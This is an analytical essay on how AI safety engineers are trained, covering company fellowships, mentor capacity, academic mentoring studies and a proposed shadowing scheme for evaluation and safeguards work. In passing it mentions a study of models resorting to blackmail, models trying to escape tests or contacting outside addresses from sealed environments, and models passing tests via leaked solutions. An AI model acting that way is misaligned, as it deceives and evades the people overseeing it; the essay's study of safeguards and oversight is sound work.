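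Anthropic already brings people to its headquarters for other temporary work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, experts in science, philosophy and other subjects will spend four months there on fixed-term contracts from January 2027. They will build evaluations and training environments that test how well Claude reasons in their fields. Claude's training already draws on datasets from an earlier group. The new fellows will earn $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months, while a safety fellow would earn roughly $67,000 over the same period at the early 2026 rate. The science track requires a doctorate and professional experience, which may explain much of the difference.

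### Engineers who move to safety work inside a company

A company's employees can learn to run its safeguards without first becoming fellows. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had paused most new features. Some researchers who had been training models also moved to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

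Anthropic's account describes no training for the engineers. They may not have needed much, because many of the changes were ordinary security engineering. For example, the company set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services check each other's identity before communicating. Product engineers would already have known much of the company's software, and a specialist could check their changes before they took effect.

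Engineers who transferred from other teams already knew the company, unlike outside fellows. But that knowledge wouldn't teach them to recognise when a model was trying to escape from a test. An engineer who moves from product features to network security may be able to help within days, while someone who has to judge a model's behaviour probably needs closer supervision.

The criteria for returning to normal work are also weak evidence of what individuals learned, because they applied to teams. A team could meet them by fixing its systems even if only one member understood the fixes. Anthropic could learn more by recording when each engineer first did a safety task without correction, and whether problems with the work appeared later.

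A second round of transfers began in the autumn. Mathur reports that by 30 November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also delayed training its next model from November to January. The first group came mainly from the teams that train models and run them for users, so they should find monitoring more familiar than product engineers would. Alignment work may take them longer to learn because it also requires research taste.

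Anthropic has copied medical training more closely for a different kind of engineer. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers* describes a scheme for people who set up Claude at other businesses. The scheme starts with a few days of teaching, during which engineers work through a simulated project, from choosing a use for the model to reviewing its security. After passing a practical exam, each engineer leads a real project at their own company for 12 weeks with support from Anthropic's engineers, then takes a final assessment.

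Trainees are signed off in stages, with one exam before they do real work and another before they work independently. The first engineers won't finish until early 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they do. But Anthropic has at least decided what a trainee in this job must show before working independently. It doesn't appear to have published anything similar for people who run its own safeguards.

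### Who chooses the questions and who gets the people

The best argument for company placements is that fellows learn from people who work on the most advanced models. These mentors know which attacks reach real products and which published defences are too slow or expensive to use. A good fellow may also get a job at the company, and employers tend to think people learn production safety work on the job anyway.

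Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If so, training careful people for those jobs could reduce the risks directly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. People who share that view may want more newcomers to work on questions that companies have less reason to fund, such as how a government could check a company's safety claims.

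Companies have a lot of influence over what their fellows study. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects that fit its research priorities, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. OpenAI describes its fellowship as support for independent research, but it chooses the fellows, names the priority areas and provides the mentors. Fellows who hope for a job at the company have one more reason to stay close to their mentors' research, as Shimi worried apprentices would.

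The blackmail study showed advanced models behaving badly, which suggests that companies don't simply suppress awkward results. They are more likely to influence the field by affecting which projects people propose. This is hard to detect from published papers, because a missing topic may be unimportant, too difficult to finish in four months or unwelcome to the company. Researchers could compare the projects that fellows suggest before they meet their mentors with the ones they end up doing.

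Mentors may be under pressure too. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research until he left in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his farewell message, in which he wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said the same of himself and of society, and the quoted passage doesn't mention fellows or any particular project. Still, a newcomer who learns from people under such pressure may come to see their compromises as normal.

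Companies also hire many of the people they train. If 35% of 200 fellows joined Anthropic, that would be 70 people, more than the whole MATS cohort of winter 2023–24. By the time OpenAI announced its residency, it had hired more than 20 people through its earlier mentorship schemes, about one in six of its technical staff.

Whether this harms the rest of the field depends on what those people would otherwise have done. A physicist who would never have worked on AI safety adds to the field wherever she ends up. If she would have joined a government institute that tests Anthropic's models, the public has lost an independent researcher to Anthropic. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows into safety jobs elsewhere, but it hasn't said how many wanted those jobs before the fellowship. Following up with both accepted and rejected applicants would help answer this question, as it would at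 MATS.

A programme with mentors from many organisations should spread people more widely. Astra's first cohort went to non-profits and government institutes as well as to AI companies. One of its fellows, Aryan Bhatt, worked closely with a mentor from Redwood Research, later joined the organisation and now runs a team there. He is also on Astra's list of mentors, so the organisation that hired him now helps to train other newcomers. Companies that hire their fellows can also help to train newcomers if they give those hires time to teach.

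Fellowships may become a more important way into AI companies if those companies hire fewer beginners directly. The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a short Russian news item about an internal Anthropic report, says that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of the company's new technical hires within a year. The figure covers all technical jobs, not just safety, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence. If the figure is right, more newcomers will have to prove themselves on a fellowship project before they can work on the systems they want to make safe.

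## How many trainees a mentor can take

Many AI safety organisations outside the big companies also hire few beginners. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, mostly about technical work. They said the field has plenty of talented newcomers but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality falls, so an organisation with money for new staff can still be unable to take them on.

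Employers respond by hiring people who need little supervision. A bad hire would use up time they can't spare, so they trust an interview or a published paper less than a reference from a researcher they know. Newcomers therefore need a mentor's reference to get a job where they would be mentored. Fellowships can provide that first mentor, which helps explain the competition for places. But interviewees said a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision.

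Interviewees also described production work that outside fellows can't practise. An engineer who puts safeguards into products has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside the leading companies, which fill most of these jobs from their own engineering staff.

MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, and doesn't report how many of the 23 people made each point. It also has an interest in the answer, since it trains newcomers, concludes that programmes like its own are crucial and ends by asking for donations. An employer who prefers experienced staff might describe that preference as a shortage of supervisors. Contrary to the general picture, MATS also found that some larger organisations clearly had room for more people but couldn't hire them because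 of internal limits on headcount.

### The arithmetic of mentor capacity

Mentor capacity is the number of trainees that the available mentors can supervise at once to a given standard. How many people a scheme trains in a year also depends on how long each one stays:

trainees a year = mentors × trainees per mentor × 12 ÷ length of the scheme in months

Suppose a six-month scheme runs twice a year with 20 mentors, who each have 5 hours a week for trainees. All the inputs in this example are assumptions. If each trainee gets 5 hours a week, each mentor can take one, and the scheme trains 40 people a year. If each trainee gets 1.5 hours, each mentor can take three, and the scheme trains 120 people a year.

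Some trainees will later become mentors themselves. If 10% of the smaller scheme's 40 trainees do so, each year's group produces four new mentors. The larger scheme, with 120 trainees, produces more than four only if over 3.3% of them become mentors, which is a third of the smaller scheme's rate.

Small changes in the inputs affect the comparison. Mentors also answer messages and read drafts between meetings. If this adds half an hour a week per trainee in the larger scheme, each mentor has time for only two trainees. The scheme then trains 80 people, and 5% of them have to become mentors for it to match the smaller scheme.

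Counting future mentors also leaves out the work of graduates who don't become mentors. If close supervision produces much better engineers, the smaller scheme could be the better choice even if fewer of its graduates go on to teach. Under either scheme, existing mentors give up hours immediately, and it may take years for new mentors to be ready.

The number of trainees a mentor can take depends most on how many hours each trainee needs, and no AI safety programme appears to have measured this. Academic science has much better records of how people fared when they shared a supervisor with many others.

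### Scientists who trained in large groups

Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, studied almost the same trade-off. They combined a public database of who trained whom with publication records, covering 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. For each trainee, they counted everyone the same mentor trained in the five years before and after the trainee's graduation. They called the group big if its size was in the top quarter for that graduation year, and small if in the bottom quarter.

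Xing and colleagues counted a scientist as having "survived" in academia if she trained at least one scientist of her own within 25 years of graduating. Their survival rate is therefore the share of trainees who become mentors, which had to be assumed in the example above. Among people who graduated in the 1990s, the rate was 30% to 40% lower for those from big groups.

Even with a fall of that size, the larger scheme would produce more mentors. If 10% of closely supervised trainees become mentors, 6% to 7% of the others would, and the larger scheme would produce seven or eight mentors from each year's trainees instead of four. But these scientists spent years with their mentors, and the groups they came from may not have differed in size by a factor of three. A trainee who gets 39 hours of a mentor's time over six months may fall much further short of the supervision a beginner needs.

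The scientists from big groups who did survive averaged more citations and more trainees than survivors from small groups, and were more likely to be among the most cited people in their field. When Xing and colleagues included the people who had dropped out, scientists from small groups did better on citations in all three fields, and on the number of trainees in every field except chemistry. A programme that looked only at graduates still working in the field could therefore conclude that large groups were better for everyone.

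Big groups may attract different people, so the researchers also compared trainees who were similar in their early publications, their mentor's output and other respects. Those in big groups still had lower odds of survival. Trainees whose mentors published more papers a year were also less likely to survive, which suggests that these mentors had less time for them.

Joint papers provide some further evidence for this. In big groups, trainees who stayed had usually written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out. In small groups there was no noticeable difference, perhaps because every trainee got a fair share of the mentor's attention. But mentors may have chosen to write with the trainees who already looked most promising, in which case the papers would reflect the trainees' talent as much as the mentor's teaching.

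Xing and colleagues counted only papers from the training period, so their result is compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding that protégés did better if they co-authored less with their mentors.

The University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) describes the published version of the study, which uses data on more than 1.5 million researchers and has the same main result. Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, suggests that competition for the mentor's time may be the cause. Her own research group, NERDS, is fairly large but has several mentors who aren't too busy. If she is right, a programme can grow safely if it adds mentors as fast as trainees.

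Trainees in a small group don't necessarily get more of their mentor's attention, however. preLights' *Mentoring practices predictive of doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort* summarises a study in which students in both very small and large laboratories tended to meet with their mentors less often.

The survival figures also have a weakness that matching can't fully remove. Volunteers built the database, and they may have recorded some little-known mentors only because a student of theirs became successful. Small groups would then seem to produce more survivors than they did. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that some relationships are missing, but think their methods reduce the problem. They also got similar results when they defined survival as still publishing ten years later.

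A chemist who leaves university for a good job in industry counts as a dropout. The equivalent in AI safety would be to count an engineer as a failure for running a company's monitors for 20 years but never training anyone.

### When in a career people mentor

An older study of mathematicians suggests that the timing of mentoring matters as well as the amount. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a record of mathematicians and their supervisors, to examine whether mentors who trained many people produced protégés who did the same. It covered 7,259 people who graduated between 1900 and 1960.

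To find out how many protégés to expect by chance, they made 1,000 artificial versions of the family tree. Each version kept everyone's graduation year and number of protégés, but shuffled who had trained whom. The real tree differed from these in three ways:

| Mentor's protégés over a whole career | When the protégé graduated | Number of people the protégé later trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | At any point in the mentor's career | 37% more than expected |
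| 10 or more | In the first third of the mentor's career | 29% more than expected |
| 10 or more | In the last third of the mentor's career | 31% fewer than expected |

Malmgren and colleagues counted protégés over a whole career, so the first row doesn't show how many people a mentor taught at once. A mathematician who trained 12 people in 36 years could have taught them one at a time. The row may still support small numbers, if mentors who taught only one or two people gave them more time. But people with an aptitude for mentoring may also have chosen these mentors, or been chosen by them.

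The contrast between early and late protégés is more useful, because the same set of mentors taught both, so a fixed difference in teaching ability can't explain it. Successful mentors may have spent less time on each student as they took on other commitments, or ambitious students may have preferred supervisors whose careers were still rising. Either way, the result gives some reason to recruit mentors early in their careers. But it comes from a single academic subject several decades ago, and a doctoral supervisor in 1930 had a very different job from someone who spends three months guiding an AI safety project.

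### Getting more from each hour

Programmes have tried several ways to teach more people with the same mentors. The table shows what 20 mentors with 5 hours a week could do in theory if each trainee stayed for six months.

| How each mentor uses the 5 hours | Trainees per mentor | Trainees a year | Mentor time for each trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trainee | 1 | 40 | 130 hours |
| Three trainees, 1.5 hours each | 3 | 120 | 39 hours |
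| A team of four, taught together | 4 | 160 | 130 hours, shared with the team |
| Twenty trainees, half an hour a fortnight each | 20 | 800 | 6.5 hours |

LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, puts participants in teams of three or four. Each team writes one research paper with an experienced supervisor and further support from LASR's staff. In the first week, participants learn about and criticise a handful of projects, which gives them some practice in research taste before they say which projects they prefer.

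When trainees work as a team instead of each getting a separate share of the supervisor's time, they can all listen when she explains a mistake to one of them. Wentworth thought his teams of about three stayed more focused than Aysajan had alone. But the supervisor sees less of each person's work. Someone who spends three months drawing the team's graphs may never design a test, and the supervisor will find it harder to write the detailed personal reference that employers want.

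LASR says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The figure appears in a call for applications and has the same weaknesses as MATS's figure for its alumni.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) runs three-month, part-time research projects online. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, about 50% more than in the previous round. Trainees usually work 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours in total, compared with about 480 in the main part of MATS.

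SPAR can offer so many projects partly because it recruits a wider range of mentors. It typically looks for research experience equal to that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, and doesn't require previous mentoring experience. Kairos, which runs SPAR, reported 309 trainees on 80 projects in autumn 2025, or nearly four per project. SPAR expected most mentors in that round to spend 2 to 15 hours a week. A mentor with four trainees would therefore have between half an hour and almost four hours a week for each.

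Recent trainees still remember what beginners don't know, which is why the Bristol hospital course used them as teachers. But few people at that stage have seen many evaluations go wrong, so their trainees may get sound help with code and weaker advice about whether a result means anything. SPAR has hundreds of trainees in each round, so it could compare the later careers of those taught by new and experienced mentors.

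A course can teach the common material to many trainees at once, so senior researchers don't have to explain basic methods to each one. ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the machine learning that AI safety researchers and engineers need. Participants work in pairs through exercises that staff have written in advance, and they can message a teaching assistant when they get stuck. The course held in May and June 2026 received 571 applications, and 26 people completed it.

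ARENA's participants rated their own skill at evaluations as 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. They thought learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks, while the taught part lasts four. These figures are self-assessments, collected on the last day of a course the participants had enjoyed. ARENA also reports that six participants had jobs in AI safety starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

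ARENA's week on evaluations also shows the limits of a taught course. Participants estimated that they could have learned the material on their own in 1.3 weeks, so the course saved them much less time that week than in the rest of the program. Some said the exercises didn't quickly show them whether they were on the right track, and wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. ARENA could fairly easily add more on statistics, but an experienced engineer would probably teach the rest better by going through a few weak evaluations with participants.

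A course in basic coding and machine learning would save mentors time that they could spend on more trainees. Suppose each trainee would otherwise need 30 hours of a mentor's help with these subjects, and the course cuts that by 20 hours. Twenty mentors with one trainee each would then save 400 hours per cohort, enough to give three more people 130 hours each.

Some mentoring schemes only arrange occasional conversations. In the pilot of Mentorship in AGI Safety (MAGIS), which AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS ran together, each pair met about six times over three months. The organisers say participants found it useful. But the organisers were unpaid, and when many of them took new jobs or other demanding projects, they couldn't continue the programme in its original form. In late 2025 they invited AI safety mentors to join a broader scheme for scientists, in which mentors are asked to give at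 least two hours a month.

In AI Safety Mentors and Mentees, a pilot that began in June 2022, five mentors met 10 to 15 trainees for 30 to 60 minutes every one to four weeks. When the organisers assessed the pilot, three trainees had finished or nearly finished. Those three estimated that it had raised their chances of going further into AI safety by 15, 20 and 30 percentage points, and had saved them zero, three and ten months. Three of the five mentors thought the pilot had been worth their time, and the other two weren't sure.

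If these estimates are even roughly right, light mentoring achieves a lot for the time it takes. The organisers thought 5 to 15 hours of a mentor's time would be worthwhile if it raised a trainee's chance of a full-time career in the field by 10 percentage points. At that rate, mentoring ten trainees for 10 hours each would add one person to the field on average. But three people's guesses about their own futures are very weak evidence. Mentors also spent the time mostly on what to read, whom to talk to and where to apply, which they can cover in half an hour. No one could learn to judge a doubtful evaluation that way, so the 800 people in the last row of the table would have received career advice rather than an apprenticeship.

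### Whether AI tools can take over some of the teaching

Trainees can now ask a language model why a test crashed instead of waiting for their next meeting with a mentor. This should save mentors some time, but direct evidence is hard to find. In ARENA's surveys, participants in two earlier rounds estimated that they would need 3.5 and then 3.2 weeks to learn the interpretability material on their own, while the 2026 group estimated 2.4 weeks. Better AI tools may have made studying alone faster. But the drop could also be because the 2026 group had more people with doctoral training than any before it, or because the material had changed.

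The people MATS interviewed were more worried about how AI tools affect junior work. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were starting to have AI agents build whole features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they could spot and fix badly designed code. Juniors often accepted what the model produced, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people who have research taste and can check an AI system's output.

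Giving simple tasks to models is a problem for apprenticeship because beginners learn from those tasks, as tailors' apprentices learned from sewing on buttons. If a model marks every transcript in which the run broke, the team saves money, but a newcomer loses the practice that would have taught her to check the model. Employers also have a reason to leave training to others, because the employer who trains a beginner pays for her slow work, and another organisation may hire her once she is experienced.

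The prediction may turn out to be wrong. When MATS did the interviews, technical teams still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, the sort of work they expected AI to take over. MATS later told a reader that it hadn't formally checked whether its 2024 predictions had held up. The reported fall in junior hiring at Anthropic fits the worry, but doesn't show that AI was the cause.

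A team could keep simple tasks as exercises after it stops needing people to do them. For example, a trainee could mark 100 transcripts before seeing the model's marks. If the two disagree on 12, her mentor reads those 12 with her, plus perhaps five where they agree, in case both made the same mistake. The mentor reads 17 transcripts instead of 100, and spends most of that time on the difficult cases. To test whether this works, the team could give some trainees the model's marks from the start, then compare how well the two groups spot a broken checking program a month later.

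AI tools are less likely to help with the other things a mentor provides. An employer who relies on a trusted colleague's reference won't accept one from a chatbot, and a person still has to take responsibility for letting a trainee work alone.

### Recruiting people in mid-career

If supervision is scarce, one option is to recruit people who need less of it. A software engineer with ten years' experience already knows how to navigate a large codebase, test changes and recover from a bad release. The interviewees said that production safety work needs senior engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. An experienced engineer is also more likely to notice when an AI tool has written bad code.

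If mid-career recruits in the earlier example needed 2.5 hours of mentoring a week instead of 5, the 20 mentors could train 80 of them a year without changing the length of the scheme. Some of these recruits will have supervised juniors before, so they could also start mentoring sooner than a graduate would. Like the other inputs, the 2.5 hours is an assumption, and no programme seems to have published how much help its older and younger trainees needed.

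Some programmes already take such people. LASR's participants have included engineers with a decade at Google, and earlier ARENA groups leaned towards mid-career software engineers. But in 2026, only four of ARENA's 26 participants had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year. ARENA presents the shift towards academics as a strength, and it may suit research, but it does less to relieve the shortage of people who can run production systems.

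Mid-career people also have more to give up. LASR pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, equivalent to about £60,000 a year, and provides food, office space and flights. A senior engineer could still be taking a large pay cut, with no job guaranteed at the end, and may not be able to move to London for three months.

Part-time courses can let people train without leaving their jobs. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, teaches ARENA's material in person on 14 Saturdays in cities across the Asia-Pacific region. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that the first course took 21 of its 46 applicants. The course had to leave out some material because all of ARENA would have taken 25 weeks at that pace. TARA makes it easier to start, but it can't provide the months of supervised work that come afterwards.

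Experience in another field may also reduce the need for supervision less than it seems, just as air traffic controllers need long retraining when they transfer. A good software engineer is used to programs that do what their code specifies, and might trust a model's report of its own work without checking it. Even if she needed no help with the code, she would need help with the judgement that mentors find hardest to teach.

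The dependence on references is another obstacle, because a senior engineer's excellent references may come from managers whom nobody in AI safety knows. Some of the organisations MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which they thought would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer placement. The trials would produce little research, but in a month an experienced engineer could show quite a lot of what she can do. For production work, she might do better still to take an ordinary engineering job at an AI company and transfer later, since the companies prefer to fill safeguards posts from within. However, the transfer might never come, and in the meantime she could be helping to build the systems she had hoped to make safer.

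## What a six-month shadowing scheme for AI safety engineers would involve

Searches of the web, research preprints and news found no published proposal for a six-month shadowing scheme for AI safety engineers, or any trial of one. A company could be running something similar without having described it. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes the research programmes open to outsiders as mentored schemes that produce a paper or a project.

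Some schemes have the right length or name but teach something else. Some of Anthropic's new residents will be able to stay for six months, but they work on research problems with a mentor and don't learn to run the company's safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). England's new AI apprenticeship lasts 18 months, and FE News' *Skills England launches Level 4 Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Automation Practitioner Apprenticeship* reports that apprentices learn where AI can save their employers time. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, offers no internships, though its staff mentor on fellowships, according to its page *We’re hiring*.

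The scheme below is therefore modelled on how other occupations train people. Nobody has tested it, and the stage lengths are guesses.

### How the existing schemes compare

| Trainees | Length | What they may do | Who can step in | Who signs them off | How soon mistakes show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical residents | Several years | Parts of an operation, then all of it | The surgeon across the table, later only when called | Supervisors, task by task | Minutes to weeks |
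| New doctors in England | At least 4 days | Watch | The outgoing doctor | Nobody, as they start work on a fixed date | Hours to days |
| Reactor operators | Usually 18 to 24 months, traditionally with 3 on shift | Work the controls beside a licensed operator | That operator, at once | The federal regulator, after an exam | Usually minutes |
| Air traffic controllers | About 1.6 to 5 years on average | Direct live traffic, one position at a time | A certified controller on the same frequency | The facility, position by position | Seconds |
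| Google's on-call engineers | Usually 3 to 9 months | Watch alerts, then handle them | An experienced engineer | The team, by checklist, exam or agreement | Minutes |
| Functional safety engineers | Varies | Real analyses | A supervisor, before anyone builds the system | Employers or clients, task by task | Years, or never |
| Wentworth's apprentice | Some months | Exercises, and problems he chose himself | Wentworth, by commenting | Nobody | Months or years |
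| Refine participants | 3 months | Develop their own ideas | Shimi, by commenting | Nobody | Years |
| MATS fellows | 12 weeks, then 6 to 12 months for most | Run a research project | A mentor, usually once a week | Nobody, though reviewers decide on extensions | Days for code, years for the choice of question |
| Fellows at AI companies | 4 to 5 months | Research, mostly outside the company's systems | A mentor | Nobody, though some get job offers | Days for code, years for the choice of question |

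None of the established occupations requires trainees to watch for six months, so strict shadowing should probably take up only the first few weeks of a six-month scheme, with supervised work filling the rest.

How early a trainee can do real work depends largely on how long her supervisor has to catch a mistake, which is seconds in air traffic control and days in functional safety. In evaluation work, a supervisor can take a day to check a draft report but can't undo a command that has connected a model to the internet. A trainee could therefore draft reports long before her supervisor lets her change the test network.

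The AI programmes have no sign-off because fellows leave when they finish a project, so nobody has to decide whether they can take over a task. But an engineer who will run evaluations takes over work from someone else, and her employer has to decide exactly which tasks it is handing her.

### The work a trainee would learn

Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025), a job advertisement, describes the evaluation half of the job. About every two weeks, the team tests an unreleased model in thousands of runs across hundreds of environments. Engineers use language models to find the most interesting transcripts, run follow-up experiments, then send their evidence to the developer and answer its questions. At that pace, a six-month scheme would cover about 13 rounds of testing. The trainee could watch two, do small tasks in four, lead five with an engineer beside her, and take her final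 assessment during the last two.

The other half is running safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that detect particular kinds of misuse during a conversation and help the company decide when to change the model's response. Anthropic has advertised for someone to configure, test and scale these classifiers for each launch, without slowing the product down too much or running out of computing capacity.

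Only a company with its own product can teach both halves, so suppose one hires a software engineer with a few years' experience on a six-month contract. It should put her in a team that has time to explain things. Google describes an imaginary team that planned for two incidents a shift but gets five, and can only contain the immediate problem each time. A trainee there would hear few explanations of the incidents she saw.

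### Weeks 1 to 4: watching

The trainee sits beside an engineer through two campaigns. She has read-only access, and he says aloud what he is looking for. During the second campaign, he picks 40 transcripts. Before he gives his verdict on each, she writes her own: the model failed, the model refused, the run broke, or someone should look again. About half the transcripts should contain a problem other than an ordinary failure, because if 36 were ordinary failures, she could mark all 40 that way and still agree with him 90% of the time.

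She also has to draw the path of one evaluation, from the instructions the model receives to the number in the report, and explain it to the engineer. Google ends one of its classes with a similar exercise and expects the senior engineer to learn something too, because the system keeps changing.

The trainee should stay at this stage if her verdicts match her mentor's but she can't point to the lines that led her to them. She may have picked up the mentor's habits without understanding what they are for.

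### Weeks 5 to 12: small tasks under review

Over the next four campaigns she marks transcripts, fixes checking programs and measures how often a classifier blocks harmless requests. A colleague reviews every change before it takes effect. Employers told MATS Research that newcomers need this kind of practice in navigating a large codebase and coordinating changes with others.

The newcomer should also have a small project of her own. Google suggests adding monitoring where a service lacks it, because she then has to compare how she thinks the system works with how it behaves. For example, she might count the requests that a classifier never checked because it timed out.

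The trainee shows she is ready to move on by finding faults that her mentor has planted. Over the eight weeks he gives her 30 sets of results, 12 of them spoiled by a broken checking program, a leaked password or something similar. She has to find at least 11 of the 12 without rejecting more than two or three of the sound ones. A trainee who notices 95% of such faults would pass the 11-fault mark about 88% of the time, and one who notices 70% would reach it about 9% of the time. If he planted only four faults, the weaker trainee would find them all 24% of the time.

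A good score shouldn't be enough if she often submits code that she can't explain, perhaps because an AI tool wrote it.

### Weeks 13 to 22: reverse shadowing

The trainee now leads five campaigns. She decides which tests to run, reads the transcripts, plans the follow-up experiments and drafts the report. Her mentor reads a separate sample of transcripts and doesn't share his conclusions until she has reached her own. He approves any change to the test network and reads the report before it goes out. On two days a week she also handles classifier alerts, with the engineer on call beside her.

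Suppose a new model passes a hacking test in 40 of 50 runs, and the previous model passed in 5. Before her mentor comments, the trainee writes down her explanation, how sure she is and what she would do next. She might write that she doesn't trust the result because the model finished in four steps and the test should take about 20. Her next step might be to look for a leaked solution. Over five campaigns, these notes would show whether her mentor is correcting her less often, and whether she is right as often as she expects to be.

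The mentor should hold back a trainee who doesn't know when to ask for help, however skilled she is. He needs to see her stop at least once when she ought to, and if no such situation comes up, he has to create one.

### Rehearsing rare failures

If a serious incident happens once a year on average, there is about a 61% chance that none will happen during her six months. She therefore needs rehearsals, perhaps one every two weeks from week 5. Anthropic has advertised for security staff who join an on-call rotation and write incident playbooks, and people in jobs like these could help design the rehearsals.

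In one rehearsal, classifier alerts fall by 80% in the hour after a model launch. It is more likely that the classifier can't read the new model's output than that attackers have given up. The trainee should first restore protection, by going back to the older model or sending traffic through a backup classifier, and then look for the cause. The engineer running the exercise then tells her that the older model is no longer available and the backup can handle only half the traffic. She has to choose between slowing the service and leaving some requests unchecked, and know who in the company is allowed to make that choice.

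In another, a model in a supposedly sealed test contacts an outside address, as happened in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. She has to stop the run, keep the records and make sure someone warns the owner of the other system.

Some rehearsals should contain no fault, or the trainee will learn to expect one every time. At least one rehearsal should start without warning on a quiet afternoon, using a copy of the system.

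### Weeks 23 to 26: sign-off

Someone other than the trainee's mentor should set and mark the final assessment, as the NRC does for reactor operators. A small team could exchange assessors with another organisation. The trainee runs two standard campaigns without help, and works without AI tools for part of the time. The assessor plants a few faults. Two or three engineers then question her about her decisions, as in the Navy's oral boards.

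Some mistakes should fail her however well she does otherwise, such as starting a run without checking that the test network is sealed.

If she passes, the sign-off should be narrow. She would be allowed to run standard evaluations on new versions of familiar models, and to handle classifier alerts during working hours with a colleague available to help. She would not yet be allowed to design a new kind of evaluation, change how strict a classifier is or decide whether a result justifies releasing a model, because nobody has seen her do them.

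The trainee should leave with a written record of the tasks she did and how much help she needed with each. Employers told MATS Research that academic references are little use because professors call all their students brilliant. The employers wanted known mentors to rate specific qualities, such as independence and speed.

### Difficulties with the design

A trainee shadowing an engineer sees what the engineer sees, including customers' conversations, unreleased models and the weak points in the company's defences. The company could give her access in steps, starting with invented requests. But invented false alarms contain only the complications their writers thought of, so she would need supervised access to real ones before sign-off. Anthropic is willing to let temporary residents work with its most advanced models, though these residents are established technical leaders paid the equivalent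 of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

A trainee who wasn't hired afterwards would leave knowing a lot about how to get round the company's safeguards, so companies would prefer trainees they expected to keep. Companies could most easily start with their own product engineers, but a scheme limited to them would not help newcomers from outside.

There is also no agreed measure of competence, and experienced engineers may disagree about what a transcript shows. Before the scheme starts, three of them could mark the same 60 transcripts separately. The team could test trainees on the transcripts all three agree on and keep the rest for discussion. If the engineers disagree about most of the transcripts, the team isn't ready to grade anyone. Planted faults avoid this problem because whoever planted them knows the answer, but they test only for kinds of fault that someone has already thought of.

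A mistake in an evaluation may come to light months after the model's release, or never. To get faster feedback, a trainee can read the transcripts from an old evaluation campaign, write her report, and then learn what users and researchers later discovered about the model. However, this exercise only covers problems that somebody eventually noticed.

Missed attacks are even harder to learn from. The earlier classifier catches 95 of the 100 attacks it receives each day. About 990,000 of the day's million requests get through, and five of them are attacks. If the trainee read 1,000 of these at random, she would have about a 0.5% chance of finding an attack. Her daily work would teach her mostly about false alarms, so the team would have to send its own attacks through the system and show her which ones got past.

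Apollo Research already uses automation to build, run and analyse its evaluations, so a trainee who learns to find broken runs by hand at the start of the scheme may see a model doing it by the end. Her sign-off should therefore depend on whether she can achieve a result, such as establishing whether a test was sound, rather than on her skill with one tool.

The trainee still needs to practise without AI tools. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) argues that a safety engineer who reviews an AI-drafted analysis works within the AI's framing, which suppresses her own judgement in ways she can't consciously resist. This theory is still untested, and the paper calls for controlled studies. It conjectures that the effect starts strong, weakens as engineers become aware of it, and may return when they grow complacent. If so, a test in the sixth month might come when the trainee is most alert to the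 effect, so the team should test her again a year later.

### Training people or selecting them

The four-week work trials that some employers suggested are for choosing good engineers, not training them. Employers have good reason to want to see more people at work, because choosing from applications is unreliable. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, that reviewers at the most popular ones have very little time for each application, and that even the best assessments are only moderately correlated with job performance. First impressions can also mislead. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more out of ten, and one of the two strongest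 performers had at first seemed below average.

However, a four-week trial would end before the trainee in the scheme above had done her first reviewed task. It would mostly show what she could already do, which favours people who have done similar work over people who learn quickly. Some employers find even three months too short to judge whether someone can work independently. Applicants with jobs may also have to quit them for the trial.

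*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* makes a similar criticism of three-month fellowships. It proposes recruiting mid-career people directly, based on their past work. That may be sensible for the communications, operations and management jobs it discusses, but a good record in ordinary software work is weaker evidence that someone can judge a misleading transcript.

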